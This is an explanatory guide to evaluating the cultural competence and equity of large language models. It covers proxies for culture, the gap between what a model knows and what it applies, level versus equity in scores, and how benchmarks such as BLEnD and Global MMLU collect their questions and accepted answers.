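# How to measure whether large language models adapt to and serve different cultures equitably

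## What the measurement is for and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text so that it can write, translate, summarise and answer questions. People in most countries now use such programs, and most of these people use the same few. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably under a tenth.

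The text used to train these models comes more from some parts of the world than others. A model can write fluent Indonesian and still give an Indonesian user the wrong public holiday, or table manners that a host in Jakarta would find odd. Cultural evaluation is the attempt to measure how well and how evenly a model works for people from different cultures. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a paper on natural language processing, loosely describes culture as the way of life that distinguishes one group from others. Scholars dispute what belongs in that description. In practice, nearly every test relies on a proxy, an observable label such as country or language that stands in for culture. When place and language both matter, the unit is a locale, which is a place paired with a language used there, such as Haiti and French.

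People want these measurements for different reasons. A developer may want to find the countries where a model fails before releasing it, which requires a separate score for each country. A health ministry choosing a model for its clinics cares about one country and perhaps two or three languages, so it can work with a single score for its own population. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to settle the purpose first, because the choice of test, the scoring and the reporting all depend on it. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

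### Models, benchmarks and answers

Developers train a model in stages. During pre-training, it learns patterns from a large body of text. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing a passage but doesn't reliably answer requests. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the base model further on requests paired with good responses, until it responds as a chat assistant does. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models and found that the tuned versions leaned more towards American answers, even when the question was in a language other than English.

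A prompt is whatever a person sends to the model, usually text and sometimes an image. Most people use models only through a system, in which a company has combined one or more models with a chat window, web search, content filters and other parts. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. Most tests in the research literature examine models, so a published score may not match how the finished product behaves for its users.

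A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which lets evaluators compare models. Each question or problem in it is a test item. The reference answer is the answer, or set of answers, counted as correct for a given culture. A set is often necessary. For example, the legal drinking age in Canada is 18 in some provinces and 19 in others, so scoring that allowed only one of these would mark a correct reply as wrong. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's reply matches the reference answer. If a model gets 72 out of 100 items about Korea right, its accuracy for Korea is 72 per cent.

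Items come in two main formats. In a multiple-choice item the model picks from a list of possible answers. Scoring is trivial, but with four options a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the items right, and the list itself puts the local answer in front of the model. An open question has no list, and the model has to produce the answer on its own. Mor-Lan and colleagues chose open questions for exactly this reason, since they wanted to see which country's answer a model would give unprompted. (The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science keeps the word "open-ended" for tasks with many possible correct responses. Researchers on culture also use it for short factual questions without options.)

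Open questions are harder to grade. Software can match a short factual answer against the reference, but a longer answer needs a rubric, which is a written scheme stating what a response must contain to earn each score. The rubric can be applied by a person or by a model judge, a language model used to grade another model's answers. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a synthesis of more than 50 papers, reports that open and multiple-choice tests can lead to different conclusions, because an open answer leaves room for partial knowledge, doubt and plausible alternatives missing from the list of choices.

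### Knowing, applying and serving equally

People often conflate three questions under the term "cultural competence": whether a model knows a culture, whether it uses that knowledge when it should, and whether it does both equally well for everyone. A model can pass on any one of these and fail on the others.

When a user asks in Spanish, "What is the national emergency phone number?", one of the model responses that Mor-Lan and colleagues print is simply "911". That is right for Mexico and the United States but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112. If the same user then adds "I am in Spain" and the model replies "112", the model has explicit cultural knowledge, meaning that it states the fact when the question names the country. Its first answer failed the user because it didn't select that fact without the country being named. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish between capabilities,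 which are what a model can answer, and propensities, which are what it assumes the question is about.

"911" is not always an error. Their data cover 20 countries where people speak Spanish, and the question doesn't specify which one. A careful reply might give several numbers or ask where the user is, and they accept that giving no concrete answer can be a legitimate response to an ambiguous question. The bare question does reveal the cultural default, which is the culture whose facts or habits a model assumes when the question names none. If a model repeatedly gives the American answer, in Korean and Indonesian as well as Spanish, the pattern is informative even where a single reply is defensible.

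Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give a less urgent example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. When they asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered orange, though pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered green when they asked specifically about pumpkins in Japan. They use the term "explicit–implicit localization gap" for the difference between a model's performance with and without a stated cultural context. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for most of the models and languages they tested.

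Users also hint at their country without naming it, and a model can then fairly be expected to do more. Adaptation is a change in the answer that fits what the model has been told or shown about the user's culture. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested adaptation with units of measurement, which suit the purpose because each country has a standard. In one test conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from the French retailer Fnac and later asks what temperature a picture shows. The model should answer 40 °C for a French user and 104 °F for an American. Given one or two such hints, the models almost always named the user's country correctly when asked, but they still often answered in the wrong unit. For the larger models, a prompt to work out the user's background before answering closed most of the gap between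 identifying the country and using the right unit, which would be hard to explain if the models lacked the necessary knowledge. The models tested were mostly small or designed for speed, so the size of the gap may differ for the strongest models of late 2026.

The distinction applies to manners as well as facts. An implicit norm is a shared expectation about behaviour that people follow without stating it, such as not eating with the left hand in India. A model may state this rule when asked about it but fail to notice when a dinner guest in a story breaks it. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) argues that models may need to adapt to cultures, "not just know about them", and presents a benchmark of about 2,600 such stories from 75 countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) describes a set of 9,261 scenarios, also from 75 countries. It tests what a model knows, whether it uses correct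 information about a norm that the prompt supplies, and whether it can tell correct information from a false statement of the norm. The third test measures a separate skill, because a model that follows whatever the prompt contains would look adaptable without being able to tell true from false.

Measuring these things separately is ordinary good practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check whether the thing they want to measure has components, and to measure those separately. Doing so also helps developers fix problems. A model that lacks a fact needs better data, while a model that has the fact but does not use it may need only a different prompt or a different round of tuning. Developers cannot tell from a single score for "cultural competence" which repair to attempt.

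### Level and equity

A single score cannot show whether a model serves everyone equally, because that depends on how its scores are spread across cultures. For example, three models might each answer 100 questions about country A and 100 about country B.

| Model | Country A | Country B | Average | Gap | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Q | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
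| R | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Level, or absolute performance, is how well a model does on average over the cultures tested. Equity is how evenly that performance is spread across them. P and Q have the same level, so a ranking by average puts them side by side, but they differ greatly in equity. Q is clearly the better choice for a person in country A and clearly the worse one for a person in country B. The worst-group score, which is a model's score on the culture where it does worst, shows this difference.

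Measuring equity alone misleads just as badly, because R has no gap and is bad for everybody. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own index of equality in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, and report average accuracy next to it. They had models imitate how people in 59 countries answer survey questions about values, and compared the imitations with the real answers. The imitations were more accurate for richer and technologically more advanced countries. Several ways of improving the models raised the average score, or the score of the group they were aimed at, without making the results more equal.

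Suppose a new version of Q scores 98 for country A and 34 for country B. The average rises from 60 to 66 and country B is better off than before, but the gap grows from 60 points to 64. This is a small improvement for a user in country B who has no other model, but not for a developer who promised users there that they would catch up. Whether the new version is an improvement depends on what the measurement is for, so an evaluator should publish the average and the gap separately.

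Equity in this sense can require different answers for different users. A model that gave "112" as the emergency number to every Spanish speaker would fail Mexicans, whose number is different. Equity in knowledge also does not guarantee equity in application. A model might know the emergency numbers of Spain and Honduras equally well but still give Spain's far more often when the user names no country. Mor-Lan and colleagues found this kind of pattern when they asked questions in Spanish. The answers over-represented Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua.

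### How the field developed

Work on multilingual software is much older than work on culture, and researchers long treated wider language coverage as the way to serve more people. That began to change around 2022, when Hershcovich and colleagues argued that language and culture are not interchangeable, since people who share English do not share one set of norms, while the Nordic countries have a fairly similar culture in several languages. They called for language technology that takes account of both. The first large benchmarks and survey comparisons followed in 2023 and 2024. GlobalOpinionQA compared models' answers with opinion surveys from many countries, BLEnD tested everyday knowledge, and Rao and colleagues studied etiquette. In most of these tests, the prompt named the country. From 2025, researchers began to leave the name out, as Veselovsky and colleagues did in part of their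 work, or to replace it with hints, as Miao and colleagues did. Tests of knowledge also continued. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task, a kind of open competition on common data, about everyday knowledge across languages and cultures.

Bagheri Nezhad cites a 2025 survey of 105 benchmarks, which found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and whole nations. Other critics examine construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) audited the etiquette benchmark of Rao and colleagues, in which a model judges an action acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is the right answer when the norm behind the item has no bearing on the story. The model therefore has to decide both whether a norm applies and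 whether the action conforms to it, but it gives a single answer. When the prompt contained only the name of a country, the seven models in the audit recognised, on average, 86 per cent of the acceptable actions and 5 per cent of the cases where the norm did not apply. Their overall accuracy was 55 per cent, which does not measure either ability separately. The prompt also left out the norm whose relevance the models had to judge. Singh and colleagues recommend testing the two decisions with separate questions and reporting a result for each.

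## Defining a culture and the knowledge to be tested

Testing a model on "Indian culture" requires first deciding whose habits count as Indian, which of those habits matter for the test, and what makes an answer right. For more than a century, anthropologists have disagreed about what "culture" means, and an evaluation team will not settle the argument. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) works around this disagreement by separating the concept from its measurement. It sets a working definition, divides it into capabilities, chooses observable signs of each capability, and only then turns to prompts and scoring. Critics can then object to one step without rejecting the rest.

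### Proxies and what they miss

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed the self-reported limitations of 57 papers on culture and language technology. Nationality was used as a proxy for culture in 36 per cent of the papers. In roughly 37 per cent, the researchers acknowledged that their proxy was too narrow to represent a whole culture or too coarse to show variation within a group. The people who build these tests therefore know about the problem, but they keep using countries largely because this makes it feasible to cover many cultures at once.

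| Proxy | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Laws, public holidays, results of national surveys | Regions, minorities, people who have moved |
| Language | Forms of address, idioms, the wording users type | Differences between places that share the language |
| Region within a country | Food, festivals, family customs | Class, religion, town and countryside |
| Religion | Rites, dietary rules, the calendar | How believers in different places practise |
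| Demographic group | Differences by age, gender, class or caste | Groupings that matter locally but that the designer overlooked |
| Survey cluster | Broad likeness in values between countries | Everyday habits, disagreement inside each country |

Language is the easiest of these to use, because every prompt is in one, but people who share a language can differ in culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a health question in Spanish, which could come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Clinical norms and available treatments differ a good deal between these places. Religion is also too broad on its own. Dev and colleagues imagine a user asking about Christian weddings in Kerala, where the ceremonies include one called Minnukettu. The question needs both the religious and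 the regional label, because an answer about Kerala weddings in general would be wrong, and so would an answer about Christian weddings in the West.

When researchers define culture by demographic group, their choice of groups is often a problem. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, observes that researchers mostly study the categories familiar from Western debates about diversity, and so tend to overlook caste. Leaving demographics out can still favour some groups. In the experiments of *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), models told to answer as a member of a culture gave answers closer to certain subgroups than to others, and the favoured subgroups differed between communities.

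Survey clusters come from maps such as the one by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* explains that this map places each country by two scores from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. One score runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The scores don't cover everyday customs such as breakfast or table manners. They can also make populations look further apart than they are. *A New Way to Look at the Data* found that similarities between groups in such surveys were much larger than the differences, though less so on personal moral issues.

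### One country, five answers

A national label such as "Indian" can hide regional differences. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put 611 questions about everyday life to five people in each of five regions of India. They accepted an answer for a region when at least four of the five gave it. Respondents gave the most common gift for new parents as jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery with sweets in Central India. Asked when shops offer discounts, people in the North, West and Central regions named the festival of Diwali, those in the South named Diwali and Pongal, and those in the East named Durga Puja.

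Only 132 questions had an accepted answer in all five regions, and the regions gave the same answer to 52 of them (39.4 per cent). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday knowledge in India is mostly regional, but the figure depends on a strict rule that counts "silk" and "silk and cotton" as disagreement. Any two regions agreed on 60 to 68 per cent of the questions that both could answer, so the regions do share a lot. Agreement also varied by subject. Of all the questions on traffic and transport, 22.6 per cent had one answer for the whole country, compared with 1.8 per cent of those on festivals and rituals.

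People within a single region of India also disagree. In the East, they agreed on only 54 per cent of the 515 questions that had an accepted answer in at least one region. Still, dividing the country by region exposes a skew that a national test cannot. When a question named no region, the eight models in the study chose answers from North and Central India 30 to 40 per cent more often than expected. A test with a single answer for "India" could mark those choices correct.

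### Kinds of content

Dev and colleagues sort cultural content into what people produce, what they do, and what they think or know, under headings that range from hairstyles to founding myths. For someone writing test items, it is more practical to sort content by the evidence it requires.

Facts and objects, such as the date of a holiday or the ingredients of a dish, can usually be checked against a document. To learn about everyday habits, such as what people eat in the morning, evaluators have to ask people. Norms depend on the situation as well as the place. Dev and colleagues note that leaving food on the plate can be polite in China, where it signals abundance, and impolite in Japan or the United States. Values have no right answer, so evaluators compare a model's responses with the spread of opinion in survey results. Cultures also differ in how people speak and write. *Culture is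 Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that a Korean email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. It also describes a chatbot reply in Korean that opens with the equivalent of "Good question!", which is grammatical but awkward because the habit comes from English.

Oh and colleagues argue that most cultural tests cover only the first of these kinds, which they call a "trivia-centered paradigm", and that culture also affects tasks nobody labels as cultural. They cite an audit of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, which found that 28 per cent of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. An evaluator cannot test every kind of content, but should at least not treat results on one kind as evidence about another. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, for example, prompting models to play a member of a culture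 brought their answers closer to people's on one values questionnaire but did not consistently help on open-ended questions.

### When a question can become a test item

A usable item must meet three conditions, each harder to meet than it sounds: local people largely agree on the answer, the answer differs between cultures, and the answer is not merely a stereotype.

Suppose an answer is accepted as a region's when at least four out of five people sampled give it. If 60 per cent of the region would give that answer, the rule will still accept it about one time in three, and if 80 per cent would, the rule will reject it about one time in four. A larger sample reduces both errors. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) uses cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, to check whether a group shares a body of answers in the first place. The analyst collects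 many people's answers to many questions and calculates how strongly each pair of people agrees. If they all draw on one common set of answers, a single underlying factor will account for most of the pattern of agreement. The factor's share is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. When that share is high, the method estimates the group's consensus by averaging the answers, giving more weight to people who agree with the rest. When the largest eigenvalue is only slightly larger than the second, there is no consensus, and the evaluator should not write a single reference answer.

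Pothugunta and Lalor note that, on some subjects, models came closer to the consensus than the human respondents did. They caution that this means only that the models' answers were close to the majority's, not that the models know more about the country than the people who live there.

For the second condition, *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) scores how general a statement is in each culture, from 0 to 1, and subtracts the average score of the other cultures from the score of the target culture. A statement that scores 0.9 in the target culture and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three others gets 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A result near 0 means the statement holds about equally everywhere. The result depends heavily on which cultures are in the comparison. For example, a Portuguese custom will look distinctive if Portugal is compared only with Japan and Kenya, even if every Brazilian shares it.

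In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) therefore set rules for a test on Portugal that require each answer to differ from the one people would give in other Portuguese-speaking countries. The answer must also be known to anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal, and must rest on information at least three years old. They reject "What do people usually say about politics?" and accept "What is the capital of stone soup?" Much of their criticism is of BLEnD, the benchmark of everyday knowledge, where questions such as what young Spaniards usually drink in nightclubs invite a generalisation. Moving questions between countries also produced an item about the main Thanksgiving dish in China.

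To test the rules, Branco and colleagues wrote 327 questions and compared them with 232 questions adapted from BLEnD. A large model with extra training in Portuguese beat the model it was built from by 14 percentage points on the new questions and by less than 2 on the adapted ones. They take this as a sign that the new questions measure something specifically Portuguese. But with a smaller pair of models, the lead was 1.5 points on the new questions and 1.3 on the adapted ones. Their rules also favour questions that ChatGPT gets wrong, which lowers scores by design. Several of their approved examples, such as the name of the first king, closely resemble the encyclopedia knowledge they set out to avoid.

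Agreement among local people does not rule out stereotypes, since they can agree on a stereotype of themselves. One precaution is to ask respondents what their own household does instead of what "people here" do. A test made only of items that distinguish a culture from others leaves out the large amount of knowledge that cultures share, so its score covers only the hardest part of serving a population.

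### The theoretical objections

Zhou and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of label. Drawing on sociolinguistics, they describe culture as something people build through interaction, at several levels at once and always in relation to other groups. In one of their examples, two Latina students at a Californian high school quarrel. One speaks Spanish to the other, who tells her not to because her Spanish "ain't all that". Both are using the language to claim or deny a Mexican identity, and the exchange itself reinforces the link between language and identity, which a list of facts about Mexican Americans would not capture.

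Their sharpest argument is that datasets researchers extract from online discussion record stereotypes and miss habits too ordinary for anyone to mention. For example, people in the American Midwest say "pop" for a fizzy drink, and the word is a sign that someone comes from there. Americans also know that Midwesterners say "pop", and they talk about it. A program that searches the web for statements of the form "people in group X do Y" finds this talk, so it collects the stereotypes held by whoever wrote the text. These descriptions may also be out of date. People still describe Pittsburgh through its industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or universities.

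As a more modest goal, Zhou and colleagues propose localization, the term software companies use for fitting a product to a market. The developer must say what the application is for, who will use it, and how it should behave. They suggest that for a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy could matter more than nationality. The right behaviour also varies by product. A recipe application can usefully suggest local substitutes for an ingredient, but a health service that adapts to a patient's supposed culture may stigmatise the patient. The developer still needs proxies, because a list of intended users is a list of labels, but must give a reason for choosing them. The argument about stereotypes is much stronger against text collected from the web than against answers from people describing their own lives.

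In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions from a close reading of 20 benchmarks, which they picked by hand and do not claim are representative. They start from anthropology's long move away from defining culture as a list of traits. They cite Clifford Geertz, who saw culture as a web of meanings that needs patient interpretation, and Erving Goffman, who studied how people perform social roles in everyday encounters.

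They find four ways of treating culture: as knowledge, as preference, as something people enact in a situation, and as a source of bias. Most of the prominent benchmarks use the first two. They also mark each benchmark for six faults. Their marks cover 21 benchmarks, although they give the total as 20 in the text. The most common fault, marked in 20 benchmarks, is reliance on sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western and urban. Sixteen benchmarks treat a few annotators as spokespeople for a culture. Fewer reduce moral judgment to survey scales (7), equate nations with cultures (6), take the majority's view as the truth (6) or strip away context (4). These counts are rough. For example, they don't mark the etiquette benchmark of Rao and colleagues for equating nations with cultures, although it sorts its stories by 75 countries.

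AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that social scientists help to lead every stage of the work, from defining the problem to evaluating the model. They want nationality to be treated as one layer alongside local, religious and migrant ties. They say annotators should be able to record doubt and dissent, communities should help decide what counts as success, and benchmarks should preserve disputes as data. They also want evaluators to combine all four ways of treating culture and to observe models in open-ended interaction. These recommendations are sensible, but they present no experiment showing that a benchmark built this way predicts a model's behaviour better than an ordinary one. Repeating the process in 50 countries would also be expensive, and measuring equity requires comparing many cultures. Still, the need for some correction is hard to dispute, since *Pluralistic Alignment in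 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 97.1 per cent of the 105 benchmarks in the 2025 survey were majority-focused.

Those who defend proxies accept most of these criticisms. Bagheri Nezhad calls proxies "partial windows" and argues that they mislead only when someone treats them as the full view. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of datasets and methods, treats each proxy as a modelling choice for a particular purpose, which researchers should state and justify. AlKhamissi and colleagues themselves accept that the nation remains a useful category for some questions, such as those about regulation. A proxy is therefore usable as long as the claim based on it is no broader than what the proxy covers. A test of public holidays by country can support a claim about a model's knowledge of public holidays, but a claim about "understanding Indian culture" would need far more evidence.

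### Answers change

Even a well-founded reference answer can become outdated. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair gives one country's answers to the same question in two different years. In France, 46.5 per cent of respondents agreed in 2010 that people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs, compared with 17.4 per cent in 2020.

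Saha and colleagues measure such changes by how far opinion has moved along the answer scale. In Bangladesh, the share of people who thought army rule "very good" rose from 1.0 per cent in 1996 to 13.1 per cent in 2018. The share answering at least "fairly good" rose from 6.8 to 39.0 per cent, and the share answering anything but "very bad" from 29.9 to about 61 per cent. The average of these three differences, one for each step on the scale, gives a shift of about 0.25. Saha and colleagues call a shift of up to 0.03 stable and one of 0.20 or more very strong. About a quarter of pairs were stable, and about a fifth showed a shift of 0.10 or more.

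A test that accepts only the most common answer would have missed the change in Bangladesh, because "very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68 per cent of the pairs in which opinion had shifted. Models did poorly on change too. Saha and colleagues asked six models to predict the results for both years, and kept the questions on which each model showed some basic knowledge. Where opinion had shifted, a model's two predictions were both closer to the result from the same year in 80 to 87 per cent of cases. Naming the year in the prompt made little difference on average. These data concern attitudes, and customs such as wedding food may change faster or slower, but either way each item needs a collection date and a date for rechecking it.

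### A worked specification

Suppose a retailer wants to know whether a chat assistant can advise customers in the Indian state of West Bengal. Language alone would be a poor way to define these customers' culture, because Bengali is also the main language of Bangladesh, and defining it by country would mix Durga Puja with Diwali. The retailer could write the following specification.

| Part | Choice |
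|---|---|
| Population | Adults who have lived in West Bengal for most of their lives and read Bengali |
| Proxy | A locale: West Bengal and Bengali |
| Content | Everyday habits and norms about gifts, festival clothes and seasonal sales |
| Format | 200 short open questions in Bengali, each naming West Bengal |
| Agreement | At least 80 per cent of respondents, describing their own households, give one of the accepted answers |
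| Difference | The answer differs in Bangladesh or in at least one other Indian region |
| Stereotypes | A separate group of residents removes items they consider clichés |
| Date | Answers from late 2026, with a new check by 2029 |

If a model gets 142 of the 200 questions right, the retailer can say that in late 2026 the model gave answers most long-term residents accept to 71 per cent of short Bengali questions that named the state and asked about gifts, festival clothes or sales.

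The score does not show that the model understands Bengali culture, since the test leaves out Bangladesh, Bengalis abroad and nearly every other part of life. It also does not show that the model serves minorities in the state, because the 80 per cent rule accepts a question even if a fifth of the population would answer it differently, and that fifth might all belong to one religion. Every question names West Bengal, so the score does not measure what the model assumes when a customer does not mention the state. Short answers reveal little about whether the model would address an older customer politely. A score of 64 per cent on a similar test in Gujarat, compared with 71 per cent here, would not show that Gujaratis get worse service unless the retailer could show that the two sets of questions are equally hard.

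## Collecting the questions and the accepted answers

The retailer in West Bengal now needs 200 questions and a list of accepted answers for each. It can ask local people for both, which is slow and expensive, or draw on existing material such as English tests, school exams, online posts and databases. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *BLEnD*, asking people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions about everyday life. Ousidhoum and colleagues later extended the data to 33 pairs of language and culture for their shared task, SemEval-2026 Task 7.

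### From a draft question to accepted answers

In each place, at least two native speakers wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sport, family, education, work, and holidays and leisure. Each question had to have a short, concrete answer. Myung and colleagues told the writers to avoid yes-or-no questions, purely factual ones and stereotyped topics, such as who looks after the children at home. The researchers then removed duplicates and any question that made sense in only one place, and turned the rest into templates with a changeable country name. Native speakers translated the templates into the local languages. Using the same questions everywhere makes countries easier to compare, but it leaves out whatever is unique to one of them.

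One template asks on which holiday all family members tend to reunite. Five native speakers answered it for each place. They had to be from that place and have lived there for more than half their lives, though the researchers could not fully meet this requirement for North Korea. Each person could give up to three answers, so the votes for a place can total more than five.

| Place | Answers and votes |
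|---|---|
| United States | Thanksgiving 4, Christmas 2 |
| United Kingdom | Christmas 5 |
| South Korea | Chuseok 5, Lunar New Year 5 |
| China | Spring Festival 4, Mid-Autumn Festival 4, Qingming 1 |
| Assam (India) | Bihu 5, Durga Puja 2, puja 1 |
| Northern Nigeria | Eid 4, Christmas 3 |

Both teams told respondents not to use search engines or AI models. Respondents who searched for answers would report what is written online about a place, and those who used a chatbot would add a model's answers to the key later used to grade models. The rule is hard to enforce, though. Ousidhoum and colleagues gave candidates a 30-question qualifying test and included attention checks throughout the task, but a careful respondent using a chatbot would probably pass both.

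When a respondent did not know the answer, Myung and colleagues discarded the reply and collected another, until they had five usable replies or more than five people had said they did not know. Each question drew about one "I don't know" on average, with 1.9 in northern Nigeria and 0.4 in South Korea. A separate reply, "does not apply to my culture", covers cases such as a Bulgarian being asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival. Without this option, the respondent might guess, and the guess would be recorded as a Bulgarian custom. Ousidhoum and colleagues keep the "does not apply" replies in the data.

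Reviewers from each place then clean up the answers. They discard replies that don't answer the question, such as "noodles" when it asks for a fruit, and merge variants such as "apple" and "apples". In the extended data they keep broader and narrower terms separate, so "fruit" and "mango" remain two answers. This can split votes between answers that were meant to be the same. In the Assam row above, "puja" is counted separately from "Durga Puja", although the person who wrote it may have meant that festival.

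Reviewers also list synonyms. For the durian fruit, the list might include "durén", "duren" and "buah duren". Software grades the short answers by looking for the accepted words in the model's reply, so it marks a right answer wrong if the list is missing that variant. When one team in the shared task had people regrade its Persian answers, its score rose by 18 percentage points.

A short answer in BLEnD counts as correct if it contains any answer a respondent gave, so a model could score by naming Qingming for China, which received one vote. Madhusudan and colleagues required four votes out of five in their study of Indian regions. By that standard, many BLEnD questions would have no accepted answer, because the most popular answer received only 3.16 votes on average. BLEnD's looser rule suits questions on which people differ, but it also accepts one person's odd reply.

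In the multiple-choice version, the correct option is the answer with the most votes, and most of the wrong options are popular answers from other places. For South Korea, Thanksgiving and Bihu would be fair wrong options, but Spring Festival would not, because it is the Chinese name for Lunar New Year, which all five Koreans gave. Mid-Autumn Festival is harder to judge, since it falls on the same day as Chuseok but people celebrate it differently. Myung and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, make these decisions and invent wrong options where there were too few. Ousidhoum and colleagues had annotators check every question in the new data. The annotators flagged a question for removal if a second option was also right, and could suggest a better answer if none was.

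### Whose answers they are

Myung and colleagues recruited respondents for eight of the 16 places in the original data through Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, with between 40 and 119 respondents per country. In each of the other eight places, five people answered the whole set of questions. All five Ethiopians were men, and four had a master's degree. All five respondents from Assam were women, and all five from West Java were under 30. When such a panel agrees on an answer, we cannot tell from the votes whether it is typical of the country or region, or only of people like them.

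The lists of accepted answers also differ in length. A question about the United States has 4.4 accepted answers on average and one about Ethiopia has 2.6, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. This is one of several reasons questions may be harder for some countries. Small panels may partly explain the shorter lists. The lists average about 4.0 answers in the Prolific countries and 3.1 elsewhere, although the five people from Assam produced the longest lists.

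In the 2026 extension, local people in new places such as Bulgaria and Japan decided the accepted answers but not what to ask. Ousidhoum and colleagues translated the existing questions or changed the name of the country, so that a question about the snacks of American schoolchildren became one about Australian schoolchildren. Reusing questions is a reasonable compromise for a comparison of 33 cultures. The retailer serves only one population, so it has no reason to make that compromise and should have Bengali speakers in West Bengal write all 200 questions.

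### Translating English tests

A translated test takes both its questions and its accepted answers from outside the culture being tested. Translation is cheap and keeps the content the same across languages, so if a model does worse in Swahili than in English, the cause must be the model's Swahili or the translation. But translation also carries over the cultural content of the original. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this content MMLU contains. MMLU is a set of English exam questions that developers often translate to test models in other languages.

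Two hundred annotators reviewed 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of its 57 subjects, and judged whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three people judged each question, and it received a label if at least half of them chose that label. A question with any of the three labels counted as culturally sensitive. For example, a question about voting behaviour in the United States requires regional knowledge, and one about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business requires knowledge of American English.

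The annotators found 792 culturally sensitive questions, the 28 per cent that Oh and colleagues cite. North America accounted for 64.5 per cent of the region labels and Europe for 20.4 per cent. Western culture accounted for 86.5 per cent of the culture labels, South Asian for 4.0 per cent, East Asian for 3.1 per cent and Middle Eastern for 2.7 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture concerned the United States, and these still test knowledge of that country when translated into Swahili.

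Singh, Romanou and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each language on all the labelled questions, and again on the culturally sensitive questions and on the rest. On the sensitive questions, the models moved a total of 7.3 places per language, or about half a place per model. On the rest, they moved a total of 3.7 places, or about a quarter of a place per model. The shift was larger in Chinese, where 12 of the 14 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and the smallest model from the Chinese company Alibaba fell three places.

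Culture probably does not explain these shifts. Science and mathematics make up a third of the whole sample but only 3 per cent of the sensitive part, while humanities make up 56 per cent of that part. A model that is good at mathematics would therefore drop in the ranking whatever it knew about any culture. The other part contains 72 per cent of the questions, so its ranking was bound to resemble the overall one. The researchers also built a smaller set, with 200 questions of each kind per language and a more even spread of subjects. On that set, seven models moved a total of 40 places across 15 languages on the sensitive questions and 56 on the others, the reverse of the first result. Their advice to report the two parts separately is still good, because a single score mixes skill in a language with knowledge of the United States.

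Translation quality also affects scores, but the direction of the effect varies by language. On the culturally sensitive questions in French, models generally did better with human translations. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with machine translations, probably because they had learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text. Machine translation may therefore make a model look more useful to Yoruba speakers than it is and understate the gap between Yoruba and French.

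### Exams, online posts and databases

A country's own exams avoid the American slant. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) compiles local school and professional exams in 44 languages. Examiners wrote these questions in the local language for local candidates, and an official key settles most disputes about answers. Collections of exams often lack a standard way to compare languages, but Singh, Romanou and colleagues name INCLUDE as an exception. Exams are a good source for testing knowledge of local law, history or geography, but they rarely cover everyday habits, such as what families eat for breakfast. They also reflect what an education authority wants people to know, which may leave out the history of a minority.

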